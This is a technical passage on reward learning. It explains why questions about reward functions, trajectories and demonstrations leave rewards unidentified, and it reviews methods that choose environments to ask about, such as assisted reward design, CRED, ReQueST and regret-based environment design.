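In this account, a reward $R(s,a,s')$ can depend on the current state $s$, the action $a$ and the next state $s'$. A reward $t$ steps away is multiplied by $\gamma^t$, where the discount $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1, so later rewards count for less. Two ways of altering a reward function matter here.

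One is potential shaping. Choose any number $\Phi(s)$ for each state and set

$$R_2(s,a,s') = R_1(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

Suppose the discount factor $\gamma$ is 0.9, and the potential $\Phi$ is 10 in a garden shed and 0 everywhere else. The shaping gives a robot 9 when it enters the shed and takes away 10 when it leaves on the next step. Discounted back to the moment of entry, the loss is 9, so the visit adds nothing to the robot's return. Over a whole trajectory, all the added terms cancel except $-\Phi$ of the starting state. That term is the same for every trajectory with the same start, so comparing those trajectories cannot reveal the shaping.

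The shaping matters if the agent later plans with a different discount. With $\gamma=0.5$, Rob still gains 9 on entering, but the loss on leaving counts as only 5. Each visit is worth 4, so he has a reason to keep walking in and out of the shed. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study learning from demonstrations, in which the agent watches someone act. They prove that for the standard models of a demonstrator, any change of discount removes the guarantee that the learned reward leads to the right behaviour, unless actions have no effect on what happens next.

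The other alteration is $S'$-redistribution, which moves reward between the possible outcomes of an action while keeping the action's average reward the same:

$$\sum_{s'}\tau(s'\mid s,a)\,\big[R_2(s,a,s')-R_1(s,a,s')\big]=0.$$

Here $\tau(s'\mid s,a)$ is the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$.

Suppose an airline sells standby tickets. Half the time the passenger gets an upgrade, and half the time the plane leaves without her. A "flat" reward gives 0 to both outcomes, and a "split" reward gives 10 to the upgrade and −10 to staying behind, so the ticket is worth 0 on average under either reward. In the holiday season the chance of staying behind rises to 0.9. The ticket is still worth 0 under the flat reward, but its value under the split reward falls to $0.1\times 10 + 0.9\times(-10) = -8$. If an ordinary ticket is worth −1, an agent with the flat reward buys the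 standby ticket. If Alice's intended reward is the split one, this leaves her 7 units worse off than an ordinary ticket would.

### Why reward-function queries miss the difference

The method of Mindermann and colleagues assumes that Alice judges each proxy by the expected reward of the behaviour it produces. For a behaviour $\pi$ this is

$$J_R(\pi)=\sum_t \gamma^t\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{s'}\tau(s'\mid s_t,a_t)\,R(s_t,a_t,s')\Big].$$

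The inner sum is the average reward of one action in one state, and redistribution leaves it unchanged. So $J_R(\pi)$ is the same under the flat and split rewards for every behaviour the agent could show. Each answer therefore has the same probability under both rewards, so the agent's relative belief in them never changes. This holds for any pool of proxies and any value of $\beta$.

Skalse and Abate show that two rewards rank all behaviours the same way in an environment exactly when they differ only by potential shaping, $S'$-redistribution and multiplication by a positive constant. A person who never errs and judges by expected reward can reveal only that ranking. Reward-function queries in a single environment therefore cannot rule out at least these three kinds of change to the reward.

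A trajectory query can separate the flat reward from the split one. If the agent asks Alice, "Would you rather get the upgrade or stay behind?", she is indifferent under the flat reward but prefers the upgrade under the split one. Skalse and colleagues prove that unlimited comparisons of whole trajectories, with answers that follow the exponential choice model exactly, determine the reward of every step the agent can reach, apart from a form of potential shaping. If people also compare fragments of any length, including single steps and empty clips, the shaping ambiguity disappears, and only the rewards of steps that are impossible in this environment remain undetermined. Those steps may be possible elsewhere, which is one argument for the imagined trajectories that Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues ask about.

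Mindermann and colleagues don't mention this advantage of trajectory queries when they give their reasons for preferring reward functions. It also affects how an interface should present a reward-function query. If Alice watches one run of each proxy, and the standby passenger happens to get an upgrade, she may judge that outcome while the agent treats her answer as a judgement of the average outcome. An agent that records which outcome she saw can instead treat her answer as a trajectory comparison and learn from it correctly.

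### Order without size

Skalse and colleagues show that error-free trajectory comparisons, which give only an order, can fail to determine the best choice even in the environment they came from. Suppose Alice prefers an upgrade to an ordinary seat and an ordinary seat to staying behind. If the upgrade is worth 10 and staying behind is worth −10, the ordinary seat could be worth 9 or −9 without changing this order. A standby ticket with even odds of an upgrade or staying behind is worth 0, so the ordinary seat is the better purchase if it is worth 9 and the worse one if it is worth −9.

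A person's mistakes can supply the missing information about how much more they value one option than another. Under the exponential model with $\beta=1$, someone who picks the better option 73% of the time must value it 1 unit more than the other. Choices between a gamble and a certain outcome also reveal the size of such differences, and Alice makes these choices when she compares behaviours by their expected reward. Reward-function queries and trajectory queries can therefore each provide information the other lacks. Skalse and colleagues prove that when each of two sources can settle something the other cannot, combining them always leaves less ambiguity than using either alone.

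Inferring the size of a reward difference from how often people err requires a correct model of their errors. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) considers people whose choices also depend on attention, meaning how strongly a difference in reward affects the choice, and on defaults, which favour an option whatever its reward. Suppose Alice picks A over B 73% of the time. A may be worth 1 unit more than B, or it may be worth 1 unit less and have a default that adds 2 units in its favour. The paper proves that for any set of rewards, some defaults reproduce the observed frequencies exactly, so more data of the same kind cannot determine which rewards are correct. *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (2026) likewise notes that whether rewards can be identified depends on the assumed model of how people answer. A model in which people judge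 how far behaviour falls short of the best has better identifiability properties than one in which they add up its rewards.

### How small a change is enough

The holiday season was a large change, but a small one can do the same damage. Let the chance of staying behind rise from 0.5 to $0.5+\varepsilon$, and let the two outcomes have rewards $x$ and $-x$. The average reward of the ticket becomes

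$$(0.5-\varepsilon)\,x-(0.5+\varepsilon)\,x=-2\varepsilon x.$$

This is −8 both when $\varepsilon=0.4$ and $x=10$ and when $\varepsilon=0.01$ and $x=400$. The old answers about expected reward fit both values of $x$ equally well.

Skalse and colleagues prove this for environments in general. Whatever average rewards we assign in the new environment to the actions whose effects have changed, some reward function produces all of them and still matches the true reward's average for every action in the old environment. Skalse and Abate add that, for the standard models of a demonstrator, any change in the effects of actions leaves open rewards that are as far apart in the new environment as a reward and its negative.

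These theorems describe the worst case. If Alice's rewards are always between -10 and 10, a change of one percentage point moves the ticket's average by at most 0.2. An agent whose prior gives little probability to huge, opposing rewards is therefore fairly safe against small changes, though not against larger ones like the holiday season. That safety comes from the prior, and the answers don't confirm it.

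One could also rule out redistribution by assuming that reward depends only on the state and the action. Buying a standby ticket would then have a single reward, whatever happened afterwards. If Alice does care what happens, this assumption removes the ambiguity but gives the wrong reward, because the agent will value the ticket at 0 in every season. The designer could instead assign 10 to the state of sitting in business class and −10 to that of being left at the airport. This reward depends only on states, but expected-reward answers still can't distinguish it from a reward of 0 for both. Skalse and Abate point out that the restriction rules out redistribution alone, but not always redistribution combined with shaping.

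Features offer better protection, because a feature has the same weight wherever it occurs. Suppose the list includes a second standby ticket that brings an upgrade 80% of the time. This ticket is worth 0 under the flat reward and 6 under the split one, so a reward-function query about it can distinguish the two rewards.

### When several environments settle the matter

A second environment can do the same work as the second ticket. Let $x$ be the reward of the upgrade and $y$ the reward of staying behind. If Alice's answers show that the ticket is worth 0 in the normal season and −8 in the holidays, then

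$$0.5x+0.5y=0,\qquad 0.1x+0.9y=-8,$$

and the only solution is $x=10$, $y=-10$. By the same reasoning, an action with five possible outcomes needs five environments with sufficiently different odds.

*Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) proves a general result of this kind for demonstrations. It assumes that reward depends only on the state and the action, and that the person picks each action with a probability that rises exponentially with its long-run value. With 100 states and 4 actions, the reward consists of 400 unknown numbers. The person's behaviour supplies three independent probabilities in each state, or 300 in all, so 100 numbers remain undetermined. These correspond to the long-run values of the 100 states, so an observer cannot tell whether the person likes an action for its immediate reward or for the states it leads to.

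In a second environment the same action leads somewhere else, so the two explanations predict different behaviour. There are now 200 unknown state values, 100 for each environment, and 400 equations connecting them. Cao and colleagues prove that if the environments differ enough in the effects of actions or the discount, the reward is determined up to an added constant, which does not affect behaviour.

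Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turn "differ enough" into a test that a designer can run:

$$\operatorname{rank}\begin{pmatrix} I-\gamma_1T^1_{a_1} & I-\gamma_2T^2_{a_1}\\ \vdots & \vdots\\ I-\gamma_1T^1_{a_k} & I-\gamma_2T^2_{a_k}\end{pmatrix}=2n-1.$$

Here $n$ is the number of states, $k$ is the number of actions, and $I$ is the identity matrix. $T^1_a$ and $T^2_a$ contain the probabilities of moving from each state to every state under action $a$ in the two environments. The rank is the number of linearly independent columns. The matrix has $2n$ columns, and the required rank is one less than that because of the added constant. The test depends only on the environments, so the designer can apply it before collecting any demonstrations.

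Two environments can look very similar and still pass the test. Rolland and colleagues used two versions of a 100-cell grid in which moves had a random component, 40% in one and 20% in the other. The pair passed, and the researchers recovered the reward up to a constant.

No number of environments is enough to determine the reward if part of the state changes independently of everything else, as the weather does. Alice may love or hate sunshine, but an agent that cannot affect the weather behaves the same way in both cases. The agent often does not need to know which is true. Rolland and colleagues prove that data from two environments are enough to act optimally in a third if and only if observing a person in the third would not narrow down the reward any further. Otherwise, at least one reward that fits all the data leads to suboptimal behaviour there.

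Rolland and colleagues tried this on a 400-state grid with wind. After observing behaviour under four distributions of wind direction, they could train an optimal agent for other distributions, although the reward remained ambiguous. In a model of a firm's investments, also with 400 states, the rank was 552, but full identification required 799. The data still generalized to a third environment with much larger economic shocks. When they assumed that the reward was a weighted sum of three known features, two environments were enough to recover it exactly.

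The test for a third environment requires the designer to know how that environment works, so the designer can't use it on one that nobody foresaw. Full identification covers unforeseen environments, but only if they have the same states and actions as the ones already studied. It might cover a new arrangement of grass and dirt if the list of states allows for it, but it would cover lava only if lava was among the states from the start.

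These theorems also concern demonstrations, whereas Alice is answering questions. The results should largely carry over, because Skalse and Abate show that demonstrations of this kind leave the same shaping and redistribution undetermined as a complete ranking of behaviours does. The ranking also leaves the scale undetermined. However, a small pool of proxies reveals only part of that ranking, so reward-function queries may need more environments than the theorems suggest. The theorems also assume exact knowledge of how the person behaves. Cao and colleagues warn that if the equations from the two environments are nearly redundant, small errors in the estimated behaviour can cause large errors in the reward.

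A designer who can choose the environments freely is in a much stronger position. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) proves that when a learner can observe behaviour in any environment it chooses, the number of environments it needs grows only logarithmically with the number of states.

### Small errors and large regret

A learned reward that is almost right can still lead to bad behaviour, because an agent that optimises it searches for the trajectory with the highest learned reward rather than sampling trajectories at random. That reward may be high only because of an error.

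Suppose there are 1,000 possible trajectories, and the learned reward ranks them all correctly except that it puts the worst one first. It gets only 999 of the 499,500 pairs wrong, so its accuracy is 99.8%, but the agent still chooses the worst trajectory. A test on 300 random pairs would miss the flaw more often than not. Collecting more comparisons of random pairs lowers the average error, but very few of them include the misranked trajectory.

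In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) measured how well accuracy predicts regret for language models. They trained ten reward models, networks that score a language model's responses, on copies of one set of comparisons with different shares of the answers reversed. They treated each model in turn as the intended reward and the other nine as learned rewards. For each pairing, they measured how often the two models agreed about which response was better, and how much intended reward a language model gained by optimising the learned one.

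The rank correlation between accuracy and regret was 0.75 when the language model picked the highest-scoring of several responses (1 would mean that accuracy predicted the order perfectly). It fell to 0.61 with reinforcement learning, a stronger form of optimisation that changes the language model itself. Reward models with similar accuracy led to quite different regret.

With the simpler method of optimisation, accuracy predicted regret less well when the test questions differed from those the language model later faced. Accuracy on mathematics questions had a correlation of 0.61 with regret on mathematics questions, compared with only 0.24 to 0.34 for accuracy on chat, coding or safety questions. Under reinforcement learning, testing on the same category of question gave no such advantage. The researchers could measure regret exactly, but the intended rewards were themselves neural networks,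 so the figures may differ for people.

Accuracy also ignores the size of the differences between scores. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that, for almost any two levels of accuracy, training with a reward model at the first level can increase the intended reward far more slowly than training with one at the second, even if the first level is higher. A reward model may rank responses correctly but give nearly the same score to everything the untrained agent tends to produce, which leaves the agent little to learn from.

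### How much information a safe proxy needs

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) ask how much information a designer would have to give a highly capable agent before it could safely maximise a fixed proxy. Their result covers any proxy that assigns reward to outcomes, and one of their examples is a proxy inferred from people's choices. The data on those choices must contain at least as many bits as the proxy carries about the intended reward, so a lower bound on that information is also a lower bound on the amount of data.

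Intended reward in their model lies between −1 and 1. Let $V$ be the expected reward below which they call the result a catastrophe. Let $q$ be roughly what an agent would achieve by maximising a reward function unrelated to the intended one (precisely, the mean plus half the standard deviation). Finally, let $p$ be the highest probability, over all outcomes, that a capable agent aiming for an outcome could bring it about, averaged over the environments it might find itself in. If the proxy is safe, it must carry at least

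$$\frac{1}{p}\left[V\log_2\frac{V}{q}+(1-V)\log_2\frac{1-V}{1-q}\right]\ \text{bits}.$$

With $V=0.5$ and $q=0.01$, the bracket is about 2.3 bits. If no particular outcome can be attained with probability above one in a million, the proxy needs at least 2.3 million bits. A choice between two options gives at most one bit, so a person would have to answer at least 2.3 million questions.

The factor $1/p$ appears because the designer doesn't know which environment the agent will face. Naming one safe outcome is useless if the agent can't reach it, so the proxy has to rank enough safe outcomes that at least one is likely to be reachable.

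The theorem makes the strong assumption that the rewards of different outcomes are independent, so an agent that learns Alice dislikes one red-eye learns nothing about the next. If Alice's intended reward is instead a weighted sum of known features, the bound doesn't apply, because the weights determine the reward of every outcome. Specifying twenty weights, each to one part in a thousand, takes about 200 bits.

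Marklund and colleagues extend the theorem to outcomes that fall into known groups, where outcomes in the same group have the same reward and rewards are independent across groups. They argue that $1/p$ would remain large, assuming that outcomes in the same group are attainable in the same environments. That assumption is doubtful for broad groups. A capable agent could achieve "Alice arrives on time" in almost any environment, in one way or another. If $p$ is close to 1, the bound falls to a few bits.

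The theorem also describes an agent that knows its environment and maximises the proxy without restraint. Marklund and colleagues prove that limiting how hard the agent optimises can make even a proxy with very little information better than none. Their bound applies only when the designer fixes the proxy before the agent learns about its environment. They suggest that an agent could do better by continuing to ask about outcomes it is unsure of, but leave open when this would be enough to avert a catastrophe.

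## Choosing the environments to ask about

Alice's answers about the holiday season could separate the flat reward from the split one, but only if somebody thought to ask about it. An agent with a posterior over rewards and a supply of possible environments can find some of the environments worth asking about itself. It works out how it would behave in each environment under the rewards it still considers possible, and looks for environments where those behaviours differ.

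Suppose Rob knows that each extra step lowers Alice's reward by 0.1, and he thinks the penalty for crossing a cell of grass is equally likely to be 0.2 or 1. If he can avoid one cell of grass with 1 extra step, he does so under either penalty, so Alice has nothing to compare. If the detour takes 6 extra steps, he crosses the grass under the smaller penalty and goes around it under the larger one. But under either penalty, the better route's reward is only 0.4 higher, so with $\beta = 1$ Alice picks that route 60% of the time, and the information gain is 0.03 bits.

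Now suppose the lawn is ten cells wide and the detour takes 60 steps. The better route's reward is higher by 4, Alice picks it 98% of the time, and the information gain is 0.87 bits, about 30 times as much as before. The two candidate rewards are unchanged, but the new map makes their disagreement large enough for Alice to judge reliably.

### Proposing the next environment

*Assisted Robust Reward Design* (He and Dragan, 2021) adds a search for environments to ask about to the usual process of tuning a reward function by trial and error. He and Dragan distinguish two sets of environments. The development set contains every environment the designer could test, such as every scene in a driving dataset of several million miles, or every arrangement of cars and obstacles that a simulator can produce. It is too large for anyone to check in full. The deployment set contains the environments the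 agent will meet later, which the designer cannot access during development. He and Dragan assume that some reward function gives the desired behaviour throughout both sets.

Without help, a designer may not run into an environment where the proxy fails until after deployment. The assisted version is meant to bring such failures forward:

1. The designer writes a proxy that works in the current environments.
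2. The agent treats the proxy as evidence and updates its posterior, using the same model of the designer as inverse reward design.
3. The agent draws a random sample of environments from the development set and estimates how much it would learn from the designer's next revision in each.
4. It proposes the environment with the highest information gain.
5. The designer revises the proxy, and the next round begins.

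If $D$ stands for the environments and proxies so far, the information gain from a new environment $M$ is

$$IG(M) = H[w\mid D]\;-\;\mathbb{E}_{\tilde w}\,H[w\mid D, M, \tilde w].$$

The second term averages over the proxies $\tilde w$ that the designer might write after seeing $M$. To save computation, He and Dragan assume that the designer would write exactly the intended weights. This is unrealistic, but it affects only which environment the agent proposes. The agent still interprets the designer's actual revision as an imperfect choice.

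The designer can revise the reward function jointly or independently. A joint revision has to work in all the environments so far, and the agent judges it by the total intended reward across them. An independent revision has to work only in the new environment, which Ratner and colleagues found easier for designers.

The agent represents its posterior with 500 sampled reward functions and considers 64 environments per round, so it has to solve 32,000 planning problems before each proposal. This took about four minutes in the driving experiments described below. The development set in those experiments held 274,000 environments, so each round examined about 0.02% of them. Such a small sample could easily miss a rare but revealing environment, and He and Dragan acknowledge that they cannot guarantee finding edge cases.

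### When the designer adds a feature

A proposed environment may show the designer that the reward needs a new feature. The agent then has to re-examine everything the designer has told it, because the old proxies may mean something different once the new feature is added.

Suppose that on an early map, Alice's proxy sent Rob on a detour of 5 extra steps around one cell of grass. If she chose without error, Rob could infer that her penalty for grass is above 0.5. Later she adds a feature for flowers, which were also in that cell. Rob can now infer from the old choice only that the penalties for grass and flowers add up to more than 0.5, so he has to become less certain about the penalty for grass.

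He and Dragan handle this by recomputing the posterior from the beginning with the new feature included. The agent needs the old environments themselves for this, since a record of old feature totals would not include flowers. The way they calculate an old proxy's likelihood is questionable, because it compares the proxy with alternatives that use the new feature, and the designer could not have written those at the time. If an old proxy sent Rob through flowers, the agent may conclude that Alice doesn't mind them, even though she had no way to penalise them. Comparing each proxy only with the alternatives available at the time would avoid this.

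### Tests on a simulated highway

In He and Dragan's experiments, a car has to merge into the left lane of a three-lane highway with two other cars and two traffic cones. The reward has six features, including speed, control effort and closeness to other cars. The researchers compared environments chosen by information gain with random ones and with the most difficult ones, where the other cars and the cones are closest to the merging car.

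With simulated designers, searching for environments by information gain led to lower regret than either alternative, whether the revisions were joint or independent. The average of the agent's posterior also did better than the designer's latest proxy. The simulated designers made more errors than the agent's model assumed, so this result did not depend on the agent modeling their errors exactly.

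Difficulty was a poor guide to which environments the designer needed to see. Crowded scenes tended to repeat problems that earlier revisions had already fixed, while one proposed scene, a rather empty road with two other cars, made the agent crash. The current posterior's regret, relative to the average regret in deployment, was highest in the environments chosen by information gain, even though this method doesn't search for failures directly.

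He and Dragan then asked 14 robotics experts from their own institution to design rewards for the same task. The experts spent 10 minutes learning the features, then did four rounds of design. Because the experts' intended rewards were unknown, the researchers counted how often the resulting behaviour broke seven preset rules against driving too fast, driving too slowly, uncomfortable control, hitting a car, hitting an object, leaving the road and entering the wrong lane. Rewards designed with the help of information gain led to the fewest violations on average in the deployment set.

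Some of the most useful proposals exposed failures that broke none of the seven rules. In several scenes that the experts rated highly as edge cases, the car narrowly avoided a collision, which breaks no rule. Tailgating wouldn't either. He and Dragan note that companies commonly look for test scenes by counting rule violations, which would have missed these failures. A search based on the posterior can find them without anyone setting a threshold for how close is too close, because the candidate rewards differ on this. However, the study also measured success mainly by counting rule violations, so it doesn't show whether the final rewards prevented these subtler failures.

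### Searching for the environment and the question together

In He and Dragan's method, the designer still has to write weights. *CRED* (Tung, Kumar and colleagues, 2026), short for counterfactual reasoning and environment design, applies the same idea to trajectory queries. It runs one search inside another.

The inner search finds the best question in a given environment. The agent samples possible rewards from its posterior, keeps a subset that differ strongly from each other, and plans the best trajectory for each. It calculates the information gain for every pair of trajectories and picks the pair with the highest gain. This gives trajectory queries an advantage that Mindermann and colleagues claimed for reward-function queries, because each option a person sees is the best way to pursue some goal.

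The outer search varies the environment. For a delivery robot, it changes the surfaces of the streets. If the shortest route is paved all the way, the robot takes it under almost any reward, but if one stretch becomes grass, some candidate rewards favour a detour. Running the inner search for every possible street map would take too long, so the agent uses Bayesian optimisation. It fits a statistical model to the scores of the environments it has already tried, and this model gives a predicted score $\mu(\theta)$ and an uncertainty $\sigma(\theta)$ for any other environment with settings $\theta$. The agent next tries the environment with the highest value of

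$$\mu(\theta)+\kappa\,\sigma(\theta),$$

where a larger $\kappa$ favours environments unlike those it has tried.

Tung and colleagues tested CRED with ten simulated users on three tasks. The correlation between the learned reward and the intended one, measured over a grid of feature values, reached 0.998 for landing a spacecraft, 0.979 for carrying coffee across a cluttered table and 0.906 for delivery. A rival method levelled off at around 0.6. It stayed in one environment, and its queries were variations on its current best behaviour. Removing either of CRED's two searches made learning slower or less accurate.

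Choosing environments at random also did worse than searching for them, except in the delivery task, where random trajectories in random environments were competitive. These trajectories did not have to reach the destination, which allowed a wider range of feature combinations, but people found them harder to interpret.

The researchers then had 25 people try CRED and two rival methods, with six queries per task. The table shows the median correlation between the learned reward and a reward the researchers had set.

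| Task | CRED | Random trajectories and environments | Current best behaviour, one environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tabletop | 0.97 | 0.75 | 0.51 |
| Navigation | 0.78 | 0.57 | 0.38 |

The difference between 0.97 and 0.75 on the tabletop was not statistically significant, but CRED's other advantages in accuracy were. Participants also found its questions easier, with a median rating of 6 out of 7, compared with 4.5 for the random trajectories and 5 for the other method.

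The participants were expressing preferences the researchers had assigned them, not their own. The researchers told them to keep the robot's arm away from electronics in one task and to avoid asphalt roads in the other, adding that grass might use more energy. The researchers translated this into weights, such as −5 for asphalt, −2 for grass and −0.1 for paving, which the participants could not have known. Someone who followed the instructions but minded grass more than the researchers expected would have lowered the correlation without making a mistake. The study therefore shows that six well-chosen questions can convey a simple assigned preference, which is probably easier than working out one's own.

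### Situations the agent has never been in

Both of these methods rely on an existing simulator. *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy, Dragan and colleagues, 2019) instead has the agent learn a model of its environment from recorded experience. The agent uses the model to invent trajectories, and a person labels each step as good, unsafe or neutral. The person gives labels rather than comparisons, but the agent faces the same problem of choosing what to show them.

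The method, called ReQueST, invents four kinds of trajectory:

- ones whose reward the agent is most unsure about
- ones it predicts will have high reward, which expose behaviour it wrongly considers good
- ones it predicts will have low reward, which supply examples of danger
- ones unlike anything the person has labelled

For each kind, the agent maximises $J(\tau)+\lambda\log p(\tau)$, where $J$ measures how well the trajectory $\tau$ serves the purpose and $p(\tau)$ is its probability under the learned model. Lowering $\lambda$ allows trajectories that are less realistic but often more informative.

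One test used a square map with a goal and a trap. During training, the agent started in the corner far from the trap. In the test, it started in the opposite corner and had to get past the trap to reach the goal. Rival methods, whose queries covered only trajectories from the training environment, never learned about the trap, and their agents failed 75% of the time. ReQueST's queries could cover any position on the map. It learned to recognise every unsafe state, and its agent never entered the trap.

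This advantage depended on distribution shift. When Reddy and colleagues tested the agent from its usual starting point, ReQueST did no better than the rival methods and sometimes worse. The best value of $\lambda$ also varied. Unrealistic questions were essential on the map with the trap, but in a car-racing game with no shift, the agent learned most from realistic ones. A designer therefore can't tell how unrealistic to make the questions without knowing how different the deployment environments will be.

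Programs supplied all the labels in those experiments. *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback* (Rahtz, Varma and colleagues, 2022) repeated the approach with people. The agent had to collect apples in a three-dimensional arena without falling off the edge. Contractors spent 160 hours exploring the arena so that the agent could learn to simulate it, and 10 hours, about 6% of the total, drawing curves that rated each moment of the simulated videos. The agent collected two of the three apples on average, with 3 to 20 times fewer falls during training than an ordinary reinforcement learning agent.

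### Choosing environments by regret

Information gain gives the same credit for any reduction in uncertainty, even about preferences that never affect what the agent should do. Kleine Buening, Villin and Dimitrakakis (2024), in *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, choose environments by regret instead. Their learner picks an environment, a person demonstrates the task there, and the learner updates its posterior. It picks the environment that achieves

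$$\max_{M}\,\min_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{w\sim P(w)}\Big[\max_{\pi'}J_w(\pi',M)-J_w(\pi,M)\Big].$$

Here $J_w(\pi,M)$ is the reward that behaviour $\pi$ would earn in environment $M$ if the intended weights were $w$. For each environment, the learner finds the behaviour with the lowest expected regret, then picks the environment where even that behaviour has high regret. On the map with the ten-cell lawn, each of Rob's routes is worse by 4 under one of the two possible penalties, so either route has an expected regret of 2. On the map with the 1-step detour, the same route is best under both penalties, so the regret is zero. An environment where the task is impossible also has a regret of about zero, because no behaviour does much better than another, so the learner doesn't ask for a demonstration there.

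The researchers tried this in a maze with three goals and several strips of lava, where the learner could move the walls. After three mazes, with two demonstrations in each, it had located all three goals and most of the lava. When the person gave every demonstration in the same maze, the learner saw only the route to the nearest goal. Random mazes did not reveal all the goals either, and some had no route to any goal.

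Kleine Buening and colleagues also prove that if this regret is zero for every environment in the set, optimising the average reward under the posterior gives optimal behaviour in all of them. The guarantee requires the intended reward to be among those the posterior still allows, and it does not cover environments outside the set.

### When the generator leaves something out

Most of these methods assume that the generator (the simulator or model that supplies environments) can produce the situations that will matter later. The experiments are a weaker test of this assumption than their results might suggest.

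In He and Dragan's study, the deployment environments differed from the development environments only in restricting the other cars to a narrower range of positions. Both came from the same simulator, so the search could have proposed scenes much like those in deployment. In one of Reddy and colleagues' experiments, which used handwritten digits, the training environment contained only 5 to 9 and the test environment only 0 to 4, but the researchers had trained the image generator on all ten digits. The result shows that asking about situations outside the training environment helps when the generator can produce them, but not that a generator can produce situations unlike any in its own training data.

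*Counterfactual Reasoning and Environment Design for Active Preference Learning* (Tung, Hayes and Roncone, 2025), an earlier version of CRED, tested an agent further outside its training range. The agent learned from a street network with nine junctions and distances from 1 to 5, then planned routes on real maps with distances up to 405. On average, it earned 0.01% less than the best possible reward, compared with 0.33% less for the best rival, but the difference was not statistically significant. The simulated users' rewards were weighted sums of features such as distance and travel time, so an agent that learned the right weights on short streets could use them on long ones. A real customer might accept a slightly slower route to avoid a hill but refuse a much slower one to avoid a proportionally larger hill, in which case the learned weights might not hold on longer routes. The researchers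 state that they assume the robot knows the features and the user's true reward generalises to new environments.

Kleine Buening and colleagues made 20 environments for demonstrations and a separate 10 for testing, by adding walls to a maze or changing the gravity and body shapes of simulated robots. The table gives the scores in the test environments, on a scale where 100 matches an expert and 0 matches random behaviour.

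| Task | Environments chosen by regret | Environments chosen at random | One environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | 71 | 53 | 52 |
| Hopper (one-legged robot) | 52 | 56 | 34 |
| HalfCheetah (two-legged robot) | 35 | 40 | 16 |
| Swimmer (jointed swimming robot) | 69 | 53 | 44 |

Learning from several environments scored higher on average than learning from one in every task, though only slightly higher in the maze when the environments were chosen at random. Choosing environments by regret was clearly better than choosing at random in two tasks, but in the other two the differences were within the margin of error. This suggests that using several environments improves performance in new ones more reliably than selecting them by regret does.

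None of these tests involved anything like lava, a feature that matters in deployment and never appears in the generator's environments. If the agent has a feature for lava, it can detect that its posterior is still wide and that no available question would narrow it. It could then ask the designer for a better generator. Without such a feature, it has no warning. He and Dragan say that their method works best when the development set includes every deployment scenario, and that otherwise the robot is exposed to unanticipated failures. They describe building realistic generators as an open problem.

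A generator can sometimes leave out a disaster as long as it includes the approach to it. Rahtz and colleagues removed every trajectory with a fall from their simulator's training data, built a new simulator from the rest, and collected new reward curves from contractors. The agent was about as safe as before. The contractors were told to give negative rewards close to the edge, which they could see coming, so the agent could learn to stay away without seeing a fall. This would not work for a hazard that gives no visible warning or that the person doesn't recognise.

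The agent can also ask in words, which doesn't require it to generate an environment. In *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026), a robot looks for features that a person demonstrated inconsistently, as in *Asking Smarter Questions*. It then names such a feature instead of asking a trajectory query, for instance "I am uncertain about how to handle distance to the laptop", and asks for demonstrations that take it into account. In a user study, this produced more informative demonstrations than giving people no guidance. However, the robot can name only features it already has. It might also mistake a feature that the environment kept constant for one the person had handled carefully.

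### Learning from environments nobody chose

*Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Jiang and Singh, 2017) proves what a learner can achieve when it has complete control over its environments and when it has none. In this setting, a person has one reward that applies to every task, and each task adds its own known reward. For a driver, the shared reward might include courtesy to other road users, and one task might be to park.

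If the learner can choose any task, it can find the lasting reward by binary search. In each state it offers the person two actions, staying there or leaving for a reference state with zero reward, and adds a known bonus for staying. If the person stays, the state's lasting reward plus the bonus must be at least zero. For a reward between −1 and 1, the learner first sets the bonus to 0 to learn whether the reward is positive. If it is, the learner sets the bonus to −0.5 to learn whether the reward is above 0.5. Ten such demonstrations determine the reward to within 0.001.

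The learner can set a different bonus in every state, so ten demonstrations are enough however many states there are. But this is more work for the person than it sounds, because each demonstration has to show what they would do from every state. With 100 states, ten demonstrations contain about 1,000 separate choices.

The other result is more relevant to unforeseen environments, because it allows tasks to arrive in any order, even one chosen by an adversary. For each task, the agent proposes a behaviour. The person accepts it if its reward is within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible, and otherwise demonstrates the best behaviour.

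The agent keeps track of the region of weights that fit the demonstrations so far, encloses it in an ellipsoid and acts on the weights at the centre. Each mistake shows that the intended weights lie on one side of a cut through the centre, so the agent discards the other side and draws a smaller ellipsoid around the rest. With 20 features, the volume falls by at least 2.3% each time. The agent never discards weights that are very close to the intended ones, so this can't go on forever, and the number of mistakes is at most

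$$2d(d+1)\,\ln\frac{4\sqrt d}{\varepsilon},$$

where $d$ is the number of features. For 20 features and $\varepsilon=0.01$, this comes to about 6,300. Amin and colleagues also prove that in the worst case no method can keep the number below some multiple of $d\log(1/\varepsilon)$.

This guarantee requires no generator and no list of future environments. But the person has to check the agent's behaviour in every task, recognise each mistake and demonstrate the best alternative. The agent must also know how each environment works when it arrives, and its features must cover everything the person cares about. In the basic version, the person could reject a plan before the agent carries it out. In a version the researchers consider more practical, the person watches the agent act and corrects it afterwards, which is too late to stop it from driving into lava. The bound counts driving into lava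 as one mistake, the same as taking a detour that is slightly too long, and allows it to happen after any number of tasks without a mistake.

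## The work of answering for every environment in a batch

The learner that Amin and colleagues describe needs a person to check its behaviour in every task as it arrives. Liampas's agent instead acts on its current beliefs, stores each environment it encounters, and starts asking questions once it has a fixed number of environments, called a batch. Batching reduces how often the agent chooses queries and is retrained, both of which take a lot of computation.

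The questions are reward-function queries like those of Mindermann and colleagues, and each offers five candidate reward functions. The agent handles a batch as follows:

1. It picks the query with the highest information gain over the whole batch.
2. In each environment separately, the person picks the candidate that leads to the best behaviour there.
3. The agent updates its probabilities after each answer, so the posterior from one environment becomes the prior for the next.
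4. It repeats these steps with a new query, for a fixed number of rounds.
5. It retrains on the resulting posterior and carries that posterior into the next batch.

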